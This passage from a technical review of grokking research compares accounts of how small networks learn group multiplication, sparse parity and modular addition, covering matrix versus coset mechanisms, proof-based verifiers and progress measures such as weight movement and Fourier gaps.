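The 5 × 5 permutation matrices for S₅ split into a part that is always 1 and a 4 × 4 part called the standard representation. The trace of the standard representation is the number of objects that stay in place, minus 1. A representation that cannot be split is irreducible, and S₅ has seven of these. The simplest useful one is the sign representation, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

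### Multiplying matrices and taking the trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine the members of any finite group in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the logit is the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*.

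If *c* is the correct answer, the last matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case in which each frequency corresponds to a representation by rotations of a circle. A rotation by angle *t* has trace 2 cos *t*, so the logits are 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), as in the Clock algorithm.

Their main network had no attention. It looked up separate embeddings for *a* and *b*, added their contributions in a layer of 128 neurons, and computed 120 logits. They trained it for 250,000 epochs on 40% of the 14,400 possible questions.

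The finished network relied on the sign and standard representations. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only this part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, seven worked with the sign representation, 119 with the standard one, and two were always off. In the standard neurons, the product ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) separately accounted for 76.7%. Yet removing the standard part of the product raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, so the network clearly relies on something that depends on *ab*. Chughtai and colleagues worked out exactly how the neurons compute this only for the sign representation, where they multiply +1s and −1s.

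### Restricted and excluded loss on S₅

Unlike Nanda and colleagues, who had filtered the logits, Chughtai and colleagues filtered the neurons. Their restricted loss keeps only the part of the neurons' output that corresponds to ρ(*ab*) in the key representations. Their excluded loss removes that part and is computed on only the training data.

The curves again suggested three phases. Excluded loss fell with training loss until about epoch 2,000, then rose until about epoch 87,000 while training and test loss stayed flat. Restricted loss began to fall before this second phase ended. Test loss dropped between epochs 87,000 and 120,000, as the squared weights fell sharply.

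The phases overlap more than these dates suggest. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250, while it was still memorizing, and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. A run with different starting weights grokked twice. Its test loss fell, levelled off while a five-dimensional representation formed around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

These results extend the earlier findings about formation to a task where order matters.

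### Why the final values differ between groups

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups. C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈ are addition modulo 113 and 118, D₅₉ and D₆₁ contain the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₆ contains the permutations of six objects, and A₅ contains the even permutations of five. For each group, the table shows averages over four networks without attention.

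| Group | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.88 × 10⁻³ | 5.95 |
| C₁₁₈ | 5.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.60 × 10⁻³ | 8.72 |
| D₅₉ | 6.34 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.37 |
| D₆₁ | 1.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.69 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.00 |
| S₅ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.72 |
| S₆ | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.66 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.17 |
| A₅ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.82 |

Excluded loss is high in every case. Restricted loss suggests that the algorithm describes S₅ better than addition modulo 113 (C₁₁₃), but the fit of the logits suggests the opposite. Restricted loss is about 46 times lower than test loss on S₅ and about 420 times higher than test loss on C₁₁₃. However, the trace formula explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the logits of the four C₁₁₃ networks, and only 39% to 85% for S₅.

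The four networks averaged for C₁₁₃ also differed widely. Three had restricted losses near 10⁻², while the fourth had 1.96 × 10⁻⁶, below its own test loss of 5.89 × 10⁻⁶. A loss of 6.88 × 10⁻³ is still very good, since guessing gives 4.73. If the correct answer's logit exceeded all others by the same margin on every question, that margin would have shrunk from about 16 to about 10.

The filter is a more likely cause than the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues also trained four transformers on C₁₁₃ with the design that Nanda and colleagues had used. The transformers' restricted losses were between 0.008 and 0.04, far above their test losses, whereas filtering the logits had improved the loss in the original study. By the convexity argument used above for the Pizza, a filter that kept every part of the logits that depends only on *a* + *b* could not raise the average loss over all questions.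 The neuron filter must therefore lose or distort some of what depends only on *a* + *b*, perhaps frequencies too weak to count as key.

The low value on S₅ shows that the network performs better when only the part of its neurons' output that depends on *ab* is kept. It doesn't show how the neurons compute that part.

The published frequencies give a hint about this step for addition. In the four C₁₁₃ networks without attention, 27 of the 49 key frequencies have a double that is also a key frequency of the same network, counting *k* and 113 − *k* as the same. Random choice would give about 10. Doubled frequencies are typical of the Pizza's companion circles, and these networks, like those with constant attention, add their two inputs before the neurons act. They may well be more like the Pizza than the Clock, although the trace formula fits their logits closely.

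### A neuron that detects a coset

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ using Chughtai and colleagues' setup. They concluded that each neuron helps determine whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, and that the networks do not multiply matrices, except for the signs.

One of their example neurons tests whether *ab* moves the fifth object to first place. Suppose *b* moves the fifth object to position *j*, and *a* fills first place with whatever is in position *k*. Then *ab* moves the fifth object to first place exactly when *j* = *k*. The neuron gives each position a value:

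| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value *v* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

It receives *v*ₖ from the embedding of *a* and −*v*ⱼ from the embedding of *b*, so its output is ReLU(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ), which is the difference if positive and zero otherwise. If *k* and *j* are both 3, the output is 0. If *k* is 2 and *j* is 4, the output is 4, and *ab* certainly does not move the fifth object to first place. If *k* is 4 and *j* is 2, the difference is −4 and the output is again 0, even though *ab* does not move the fifth object to first place here either.

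A positive output therefore rules out one coset of answers, but an output of zero is ambiguous. As in the Pizza algorithm, adding a second neuron with the signs reversed gives the absolute value |*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ|, which is zero only when *j* = *k*. The final weights then favour answers outside the coset whenever these neurons are active. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of an object and a destination hold is enough to identify the permutation.

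The networks also used other subgroups. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign of a permutation. The two accounts coincide for these neurons, because the even and odd permutations are also two cosets.

### Coset concentration

To identify coset neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's input *f* from one of the two permutations varies within the cosets of a subgroup *H*:

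C_H(*f*) = (sum over cosets of the variance of *f* within the coset) / (total variance of *f*)

The result is zero if the input is constant within every coset. They searched the 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one with the lowest value. This search can be run at each checkpoint without any information from the finished network, which is an advantage over a restricted loss built on that network's key representations.

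In the plotted example, the median neuron's lowest value stayed near 1 and then fell sharply as validation loss approached its final low level. This is a poor progress measure by Nanda and colleagues' definition, because it gives little sign of progress before the jump.

The definition may cause some of the sharpness. The whole group counts as a subgroup with a single coset, and its value is always 1, so the lowest value cannot exceed 1. One neuron that Stander and colleagues followed had a value of 2.96 at step 100,000 for a subgroup with six cosets. The average variance within a coset was then about half the total, so coset membership already explained the other half. The lowest value would not reflect this progress, because 2.96 is greater than 1. By step 130,000 the value was below 10⁻⁵. Tracking the share of variance that coset membership explains over training might show a more gradual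 change.

More than 99.2% of neurons in the finished networks had a lowest value below 1, and for most it was below 10⁻⁶. When Stander and colleagues removed the remaining neurons, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This test is weak because it removed only about one neuron per network on average. A stricter threshold of 10⁻⁵ removed 24 neurons from the median network, and 10⁻⁷ removed 42. The median network's accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases, but at 10⁻⁷ accuracy collapsed in many other networks.

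They also changed the networks in ways meant to test the coset account. Reversing the sign of both embeddings' contributions did no harm, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the two contributions have to cancel. Replacing each neuron's ReLU with an absolute value cut the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account can explain this drop, since one neuron with an absolute value can compute what would otherwise take two ReLU neurons.

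### Why both accounts predict the same curves

Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets can produce logits that correlate with the traces. For the standard representation of S₅, the match can be exact. The trace of *abc*⁻¹ is one less than the number of positions that *abc*⁻¹ leaves unchanged, and it leaves a position unchanged exactly when *ab* and *c* move the same object there. Each such object corresponds to a coset that contains both *ab* and *c*, so the trace is one less than the number of cosets they share. Subtracting 1 from every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The correct answer shares five cosets with *ab*, and an answer that differs from it by one swap shares three. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts cosets can therefore have the same loss on every question.

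A calculation with the example neuron suggests that restricted loss on S₅ does not separate the two either, although it uses the neurons and so could in principle do so. This assumes that the filter keeps the part of each neuron's output that depends only on *ab*, which is the neuron's average output over all questions with the same answer. For the example neuron, this average is 0 if *ab* moves the fifth object to first place and 2 for every other answer, so the filter turns an uneven coset neuron into one with only two output values.

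By the convexity argument, this averaging cannot raise the loss over all questions, so an ideal coset network passes the restricted-loss test. Removing the same part leaves nothing that favours the correct answer on average, so the loss over all questions is at least ln 120, or about 4.79. Both measures would therefore move in the predicted directions as coset neurons formed. Because both mechanisms predict these changes, the curves leave the odds between matrices and cosets almost unchanged.

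Coset neurons could also explain a result that looks like direct evidence of matrix multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard matrices ρ(*ab*) from the neurons by a change of basis, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But the 25 clean switches, arranged in a grid of objects and destinations, form the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of *ab*. Coset neurons therefore contain this matrix even if no step of the network multiplies ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*).

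### How Stander and colleagues sort the evidence

Stander and colleagues consider the ablations and the correlation between logits and traces to be neutral evidence. They also found that the weights concentrate on a few representations, but they attribute this to the cosets.

Except for the sign representation, they could not replicate the first team's claims that the embeddings act as a lookup table of representation matrices and that the neurons multiply these matrices. Part of this disagreement concerns what counts as storing a matrix. Both teams agree that the embeddings are combinations of matrix entries, but Chughtai and colleagues treat this as a lookup table even if no neuron holds just one entry.

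They count four findings against the matrix account. The strongest is that neurons take only a few distinct values, one per coset, which the account's three steps do not require. Second, the final weights group neurons by coset. The average correlation was 0.814 between neurons for the same coset, but −0.002 between neurons whose subgroups merely have the same form, such as fixing the first object and fixing the second. Third, subgroups and representations do not correspond one to one. Neurons for one ten-member subgroup used different representations in different runs but behaved identically. The fourth is the improvement from the absolute value.

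Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. A third team then examined both accounts.

### One set of vectors behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and its inputs are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must come from what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest useful ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points on a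 sphere in four dimensions, which the 120 matrices rearrange as the permutations rearrange five objects.

In the complete circuit, there is a neuron, or a group of neurons acting as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these points. The example neuron above is one of them. What the earlier accounts had missed is that all 25 use the same five values *v*. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the logit of answer *c* is then

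−Σᵢ ReLU(*v* at position *a*⁻¹*c*(*i*) − *v* at position *b*(*i*))

where *i* runs over the five objects and *b*(*i*) is the position to which *b* moves object *i*. If *c* = *ab*, then *a*⁻¹*c* = *b*, so every difference is zero and the logit is zero. For any other answer, the formula subtracts the same five values in a different order. The differences add up to zero, so if the five values are distinct, at least one difference is positive and the logit is negative. The correct answer therefore wins on every question, and by the same margin.

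This also explains the effect of the absolute value. Because the positive and negative differences cancel, taking an absolute value doubles the logits. If all wrong answers trailed by the same margin, doubling that margin would reduce a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The observed average loss was about ten times higher, which is unsurprising when margins vary, because the questions with the smallest margins dominate the average.

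The improvement is poor evidence for cosets in particular. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on addition modulo 53, a group whose only subgroups are itself and the identity, so coset neurons are impossible. Every intervention had an effect in the same direction as on S₅, and taking the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045.

The revised account also helps explain which representations networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the number of dimensions to matter, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. Across the representations of S₅, networks more often learned those with smaller ρ-sets. The six-dimensional representation, which needs 20 vectors and 400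 neurons, never appeared in 50 runs. The number of neurons is not a strict limit, however, since networks sometimes learned both five-dimensional representations, even though one would need 144 neurons for a complete circuit.

Wu and colleagues knew these frequencies from the earlier paper but did not need them to derive the circuit, so the frequencies are use-novel evidence. Unlike the loss curves, they favour the new account over one in which only the number of dimensions matters.

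### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test how complete their explanation was, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They wrote a program, the verifier, that receives a network's weights and a description of its mechanism. The verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the description exactly.
2. It computes a lower bound on the margin by which the correct logit leads in the idealized network.
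3. It computes an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the questions on which the margin exceeds the possible difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

The bound holds even if the description is wrong, because a bad description only increases the difference, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. The idealized ρ-set network has the same margin on every question, so the verifier needs to run it only once. For *m* neurons and a group of *n* members, the whole procedure takes time proportional to *mn*², compared with *mn*³ for checking every question. On S₅ it took 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20.

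Of 100 networks trained on S₅, nearly all were perfectly accurate, but the proved bound averaged 50.4%. It was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for roughly half. Many of the failures occurred because the values *v* differed between neurons or because some of the pairs were missing. The bound averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither problem. Failures were about as common on S₄ and more common on A₅, where 78% of networks had one of the two problems.

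A verifier based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network. The coset account leaves the exact values of many weights open, and the verifier has to assume the worst about them, so this result does not refute the account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves such choices.

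A high bound still distinguishes between mechanisms better than a low restricted loss does. The verifier compares the idealized and real networks weight by weight, so a rival mechanism that produces the same logits from different neurons would not yield as high a bound. But the verifier applies to finished networks, and a high bound at the last checkpoint does not show whether the ρ-set circuit formed directly or replaced something else. The spread of the values *v* between neurons could be tracked at earlier checkpoints, and neither original account includes a prediction about it.

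### Deriving the structure from training

Two papers from 2026 derive part of this structure from the training process. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one layer of neurons that square their input, trained on every question for a given group. They proved that, from almost any random start, an idealized version of training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. The matrices describing the neuron's two input weights and its output weights also become rank one, the simplest possible form, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed both patterns in their trained ReLU networks.

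The theorem supports the claim that representations are the natural units of learning, but its conclusions do not require a finite set of vectors, so they do not imply that neurons are constant on cosets. Squaring makes exact multiplication easy, because *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, but ReLU neurons cannot use this identity. The ReLU may therefore cause the coset structure. Measuring coset concentration in networks that differ only in their activation function would test this. The theorem also assumes training on the full set of questions, so it does not apply to the delay in grokking.

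In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group's elements. Chughtai and colleagues had found the order somewhat arbitrary, apart from a tendency to learn the sign representation first, but they used ordinary starting weights, a different loss and ReLU neurons. If changing the encoding in ReLU networks changed the order as predicted, that would be evidence that training builds the solution one representation at a time. It would not distinguish matrix multiplication from coset detection, because a coset neuron in these networks also uses only one representation.

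## Sparse parity: a measure derived from a theory of learning

Every measure described so far that is tied to a specific mechanism came from reverse-engineering a trained network. Barak and colleagues instead derived a measure by analyzing how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, should behave on a simple task.

### The task

The network receives *n* random bits and must output whether the number of 1s among *k* of them is odd. The input doesn't indicate which *k* bits matter. Suppose there are five bits and only the second and fourth matter. The input 10110 has a 0 and a 1 in those places, so the label is 1. Flipping the fourth bit changes the label, but flipping the first does not.

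A group of bits that leaves out any relevant bit gives no information about the label, so when *k* is 2 or more, no single bit does either. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits. Thirty random examples are almost always enough to rule out every wrong set, so the hard part is searching for the right one. Methods that learn only from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent roughly does, are known to need a number of steps that grows as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*.

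Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn the task anyway, in a number of steps not far above this limit. They tried networks with one hidden layer, single neurons with specially shaped responses, and transformers, mostly training them on fresh random examples at every step. The loss typically stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then dropped abruptly, though in some settings there was no plateau.

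The obvious explanation is blind search, similar to the random wandering Millidge suggested for modular addition. The learning time can neither confirm this nor rule it out, because blind search would also take a number of steps that grows as a power of *n*.

### The Fourier gap

The rival explanation is that the relevant bits have a slight advantage from the first step. If each bit *xᵢ* is written as +1 or −1, the label *y* is the product of the relevant bits, up to sign. The network's outputs are close to zero at the start of training, so the correction to a neuron's weight for bit *i* is proportional to the average of *y* · *xᵢ*, where examples that leave the neuron inactive count as zero.

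The product *y* · *xᵢ* has *k* − 1 bits if bit *i* is relevant, because *xᵢ* then appears twice and cancels, and *k* + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The size of the correction therefore depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with this product. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, although the components are products of bits rather than waves.

A neuron whose weights are all equal takes a majority vote: it is active when most of its inputs are +1. The vote's correlation with a product of *k* − 1 bits shrinks as *n* grows, in proportion to *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Its correlation with a product of *k* + 1 bits shrinks faster, in proportion to *n*^(−(*k*+1)/2). The Fourier gap is the difference between these two correlations. With five bits, two of them relevant, the averages are 0.1875 for a relevant bit and −0.0625 for an irrelevant one.

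The gap is tiny on larger problems. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the averages are about 0.0011 and 0.00007 in size. In a batch of 32 examples, chance variation in the average is about 0.125, more than 100 times the larger of the two. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about 380,000 examples. A single ordinary training step therefore contains almost no usable signal. But only the noise changes direction from step to step, so many ordinary steps can have the same effect as one step on a very large batch.

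The majority vote is a favourable case. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that when the weights differ randomly in size, the relevant coefficients are on average exponentially small in the number of bits in the product. The gap can still be usable for three or four bits, but it is much less useful for large *k*. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) studies neurons that each read only *s* of the bits. The signal then scales with *s* instead of *n*, so it is stronger, but the network needs more neurons to ensure that some read the right combinations.

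### What is proved

Barak and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can learn any parity of *k* bits by gradient descent if *k* is even, the starting weights and training schedule are suitably chosen, and each batch has on the order of *nᵏ* examples. Batches that large make the first step precise enough to expose the relevant bits, and the later steps only need to fit the output weights. The theorem is restricted to even *k* because a neuron without a constant offset has no correlation with products of an even number of bits, so for odd *k* the signal vanishes unless the network has such offsets. Networks in the experiments learned odd parities too.

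The theorem establishes that the signal exists and is sufficient, but it doesn't describe the long plateau with small batches. To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analyzed an artificial network that splits the input into *k* blocks, each containing one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the sums. They proved that this network can learn from small batches and that, for *k* of at least 3 and large blocks, almost all the training time passes before the error falls even slightly below 50%. The claim that ordinary ReLU networks and transformers amplify the relevant bits in the same way rests on experiments and analogy.

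The artificial network is simple enough to work out by hand. Take *k* = 3, ignore sampling noise, and let each relevant weight *w* start at 0.1. If the loss is one minus the average of the label times the output, it equals 1 − *w*³, and each relevant weight grows at the rate *w*². The irrelevant weights don't move. Stopping when *w* reaches 1 gives:

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Change since start | Loss |
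|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.994 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.971 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have nearly doubled, but the loss has fallen by only half a percent. Increasing any one weight reduces the loss in proportion to the product of the other two, so the weights grow slowly while all three are small and faster as they get larger.

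### Weight movement during the plateau

The measure that Barak and colleagues propose is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

‖*w*ₜ − *w*₀‖∞ = maxᵢ |*w*ₜ,ᵢ − *w*₀,ᵢ|

Taking the maximum fits the theory, under which a few weights grow while many others only fluctuate. In the experiments, the measure rose while loss and accuracy were still flat. One of Barak and colleagues' main demonstrations used 50-bit inputs with three relevant bits. They also measured the Fourier gap itself in networks during training and found that it grew.

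A rise in weight movement is weak evidence on its own, because blind search also predicts one. Weights that wander at random typically drift from their starting point in proportion to the square root of time. But a random walk would cover half its final distance in the first quarter of the time, whereas the relevant weights in the table cover less than a tenth of theirs in the first half. The growing Fourier gap is better evidence, because random movement gives no reason to expect the relevant bits in particular to gain.

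The timing of success is more direct evidence against blind search. If every step had the same small chance of finding the answer, about one run in ten would succeed within the first tenth of the average time. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes. Wider networks also did not finish as early as one would expect if each extra neuron ran a separate search in parallel.

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) later changed the training procedure, rescaling the gradient so that the weights move as fast along its weak directions as along its strong ones. On problems with two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, ordinary training stayed on a long plateau, and the rescaled version left it much sooner. The earlier departure is easier to explain if the gradient contains a weak but useful signal from early on.

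### Three ways to combine the same bits

None of this evidence says what the trained network does with the relevant bits once it has found them. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, describe three small ReLU networks that compute the parity of three bits:

- Eight neurons each recognize one of the eight possible combinations, and the output weights give each combination its label.
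- Six neurons do the same with some overlap, so that a strong positive vote overrides a weak negative one.
- Four neurons use only the sum *X* of the three bits, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3. The output is 1 + 2 ReLU(*X* − 1) − ReLU(*X* + 1) − ReLU(−*X* − 1), which gives −1, 1, −1 and 1.

The first two are lookup tables, and the third works by counting. All three need large weights on the same three bits, and the Fourier gap would help the network start learning any of them. Weight movement therefore barely changes how likely each one is relative to the others.

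Merrill and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, using weight decay, on 1,000 fixed examples of 40 bits each, three of which determined the label. The networks grokked. To find the neurons that mattered at each point in training, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights until a prediction changed, then counted how many remained. This number dropped by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons remained.

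These sizes match the two lookup tables, and Merrill and colleagues speculate that the networks implement something like them. The number of neurons is weak evidence for that, because a network could also spread the four-neuron counting method over six or eight neurons. Four relevant bits would make a better test, because the standard lookup table then needs 16 neurons, while counting needs about five. Merrill and colleagues trained such networks and saw the same sparsification. The best evidence would be the weights of the surviving neurons, since counting gives the relevant bits equal weights in every neuron, while a lookup table needs weights with mixed signs.

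### Gradual amplification or a sudden takeover

Merrill and colleagues describe grokking on this task as a competition between two groups of neurons. A dense group controls the predictions while the network fits its training data, and a sparse, mostly separate group takes over when test accuracy jumps. The average weight norm of the sparse group was similar to that of the other neurons until slightly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the other neurons' norms decayed.

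This seems to conflict with the steady hidden progress that Barak and colleagues report, but the norm changes little when only a few weights grow. If a neuron has 40 equal weights and the three relevant ones double, its norm rises by only 11%. The training conditions also differ, since a network can memorize 1,000 reused examples but not a constant supply of fresh ones. Barak and colleagues also observed grokking when they limited the number of examples.

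The norm curves have the same hindsight problem as the key frequencies, because Merrill and colleagues picked the neurons with the largest weights in the finished network. Comparing them with a random group of the same size doesn't remove this problem. Only the timing of the growth is informative, and the growth began too late to give much warning.

Chou and colleagues found gradual improvement before the jump on this same 40-bit parity task. They attribute the delay to the network's final layer, which adapted faster than the internal representation and fit the training examples before the representation was good enough to generalize. This explanation is compatible with a sudden takeover in the predictions.

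Later work has also questioned whether sparsity and norm growth are essential. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a training rule that spreads the computation over many neurons. On parity with 20 bits and about 2,000 training examples, a measure of how many neurons take part rose from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. These runs show that a network can solve the task without a sparse circuit, but they don't refute the competition account of grokking, because they generalized without delay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled the norm, and concludes that a fall in spectral entropy causes the delay more directly than norm growth does. Spectral entropy measures how widely variation is spread over different directions.

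### A related task where the measure fails

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried both kinds of progress measure on a different parity problem. Their network receives two numbers from 0 to 47, each as an arbitrary symbol, and reports whether they have the same parity. In the four runs they examined, total weight movement levelled off early in training. The strength of the joint parity pattern in the network's last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time of generalization. Restricted loss, adapted to the task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

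This result shows that weight movement doesn't always reveal hidden progress. It isn't a failed prediction of the original theory, because Lin and Wang used symbols instead of bits as inputs and a network with four hidden layers, and they measured the overall movement of the weights instead of the largest single change.

They got an earlier signal by changing weight decay during the plateau. At many points, they raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early on, the effects had no consistent order. Later, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner and weaker weight decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. On the task with two numbers, this order appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

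The same thing happened on sparse parity with 50 bits, three of them relevant, and 550 training examples, again while accuracy was still at chance. Lin and Wang analyzed only the 24 of 508 runs that had a long plateau and a clean jump, so the result may not hold for messier runs. Late interventions changed when the network generalized but had little effect on which solution it reached, judged by whether a low-loss path connected the two outcomes. Training had apparently settled on a region of solutions by then, which is hard to reconcile with a blind search lasting until the jump but doesn't show how the solutions in that region compute parity.

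### Less hindsight, more assumptions

Unlike measures read off the finished network, weight movement can be computed during training, because its definition doesn't refer to specific frequencies, neurons or relevant bits. The experimenter also chooses the relevant bits in advance, so a researcher can track their weights separately without selecting them after the fact. Merrill and colleagues had to select neurons after the fact.

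Deriving a measure from a theory of learning requires more auxiliary assumptions. The starting weights must produce a usable Fourier gap, noise must average out over many small batches, and the early advantage must persist as the network changes and the first-step calculation no longer applies. The theorems establish these conditions only for large batches or for the artificial product network. Restricted loss needs fewer assumptions about learning to be meaningful at a given checkpoint, because it doesn't depend on how training produced the weights.

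## Predictions made before the outcome: winning frequencies and lost generalization

The theory behind weight movement predicts hidden growth before a jump in accuracy, but nothing as specific as the final state of a single neuron. Two other hypotheses about training make more specific predictions. One predicts which frequency each neuron of a modular-addition network will end up with, given its starting weights. The other predicts that a network that has grokked will lose its ability to generalize if it is trained further on too little data.

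### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. In most experiments they used all 529 questions as training data. This makes training more stable, but it leaves no test questions and therefore no grokking. Each neuron has one input weight per number and one output weight per answer. It adds the input weights of *a* and *b*, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by its output weights to get its contribution to the 23 logits.

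As in the networks of McCracken and colleagues, each trained neuron's input weights closely follow a wave. Its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency:

input weight of *a*: α cos(*wa* + φ)

output weight of *c*: β cos(*wc* + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ give the position of each wave. He and colleagues found that ψ was almost exactly 2φ in every neuron. They call this phase alignment, and it makes a neuron useful. Suppose the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The square of cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) contains a wave in *a* + *b* with phase 2φ. Multiplying this by an output wave with the same phase gives the term cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The remaining terms depend on φ and cancel when many neurons with evenly spread phases share a frequency.

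An untrained neuron has random weights, so it contains all 11 possible frequencies at once. For each of them, He and colleagues followed the sizes α and β and the misalignment δ = 2φ − ψ. If neurons square their inputs, the weights are small and the training data include every question, these change approximately as follows, where *p* is the modulus:

dα/dt = 2*p*αβ cos δ

dβ/dt = *p*α² cos δ

dδ/dt = −*p*(4β + α²/β) sin δ

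The equations for each frequency don't involve the others, so each grows independently. A well-aligned frequency grows from the start, while one that is more than 90 degrees out of alignment shrinks until its phases have turned far enough. The growth rates are products of the sizes, so a frequency that is slightly ahead also grows faster. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and it is a precise version of the kind of explanation that Nanda et al. favoured.

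Two frequencies can start at the same size, with one perfectly aligned and the other 60 degrees out of alignment. According to the equations, by the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about ninefold.

### How well starting weights predict the winner

He and colleagues proved that the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment wins, with a probability that approaches 1 as the modulus grows. The proof assumes squaring neurons, the full set of questions, very small starting weights, and equal starting sizes for all frequencies in a neuron. Their claim that a larger starting size also helps is based on experiments. They track one neuron, in which the winner began fairly large and well aligned, and map how large a frequency becomes after 10,000 steps from different starting points.

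Equal starting sizes are a serious restriction. If α and β both start *r* times as large, they evolve *r* times as fast under the equations. The equations also imply that a frequency starting 60 degrees out of alignment needs to start only about 8% larger to take off as early as a perfectly aligned one.

Random initial weights usually vary in size between frequencies by much more than 8%, so in an ordinary network initial size may determine the winning frequency more often than alignment does, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

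*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) also reports that frequencies with large initial signals or gradients were more likely to survive training. Its experiments changed the initial signal of a chosen frequency and recorded how often it survived, which tests causation more directly than observing ordinary runs. The training procedure also matters. On addition modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes a learning rule that produced networks relying on more frequencies than the reference networks did.

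He and colleagues illustrate their rule but do not measure its accuracy neuron by neuron. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report this kind of accuracy for a very small network in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained 50 neurons on the full table for addition modulo 7, using a smooth relative of the ReLU, and ran simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. For 93% of these, the simplified equations ended at the same frequency as the real network.

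With a modulus of 7 there are only three frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. An accuracy of 93% on roughly 25 neurons means about two misses, which is far better than guessing. A harder test would compare the forecast with a simple rule, such as choosing the frequency that starts out largest, to show whether the phases improve the forecast. It is also unclear whether the forecast works in a network that groks, with a large modulus and only part of the data.

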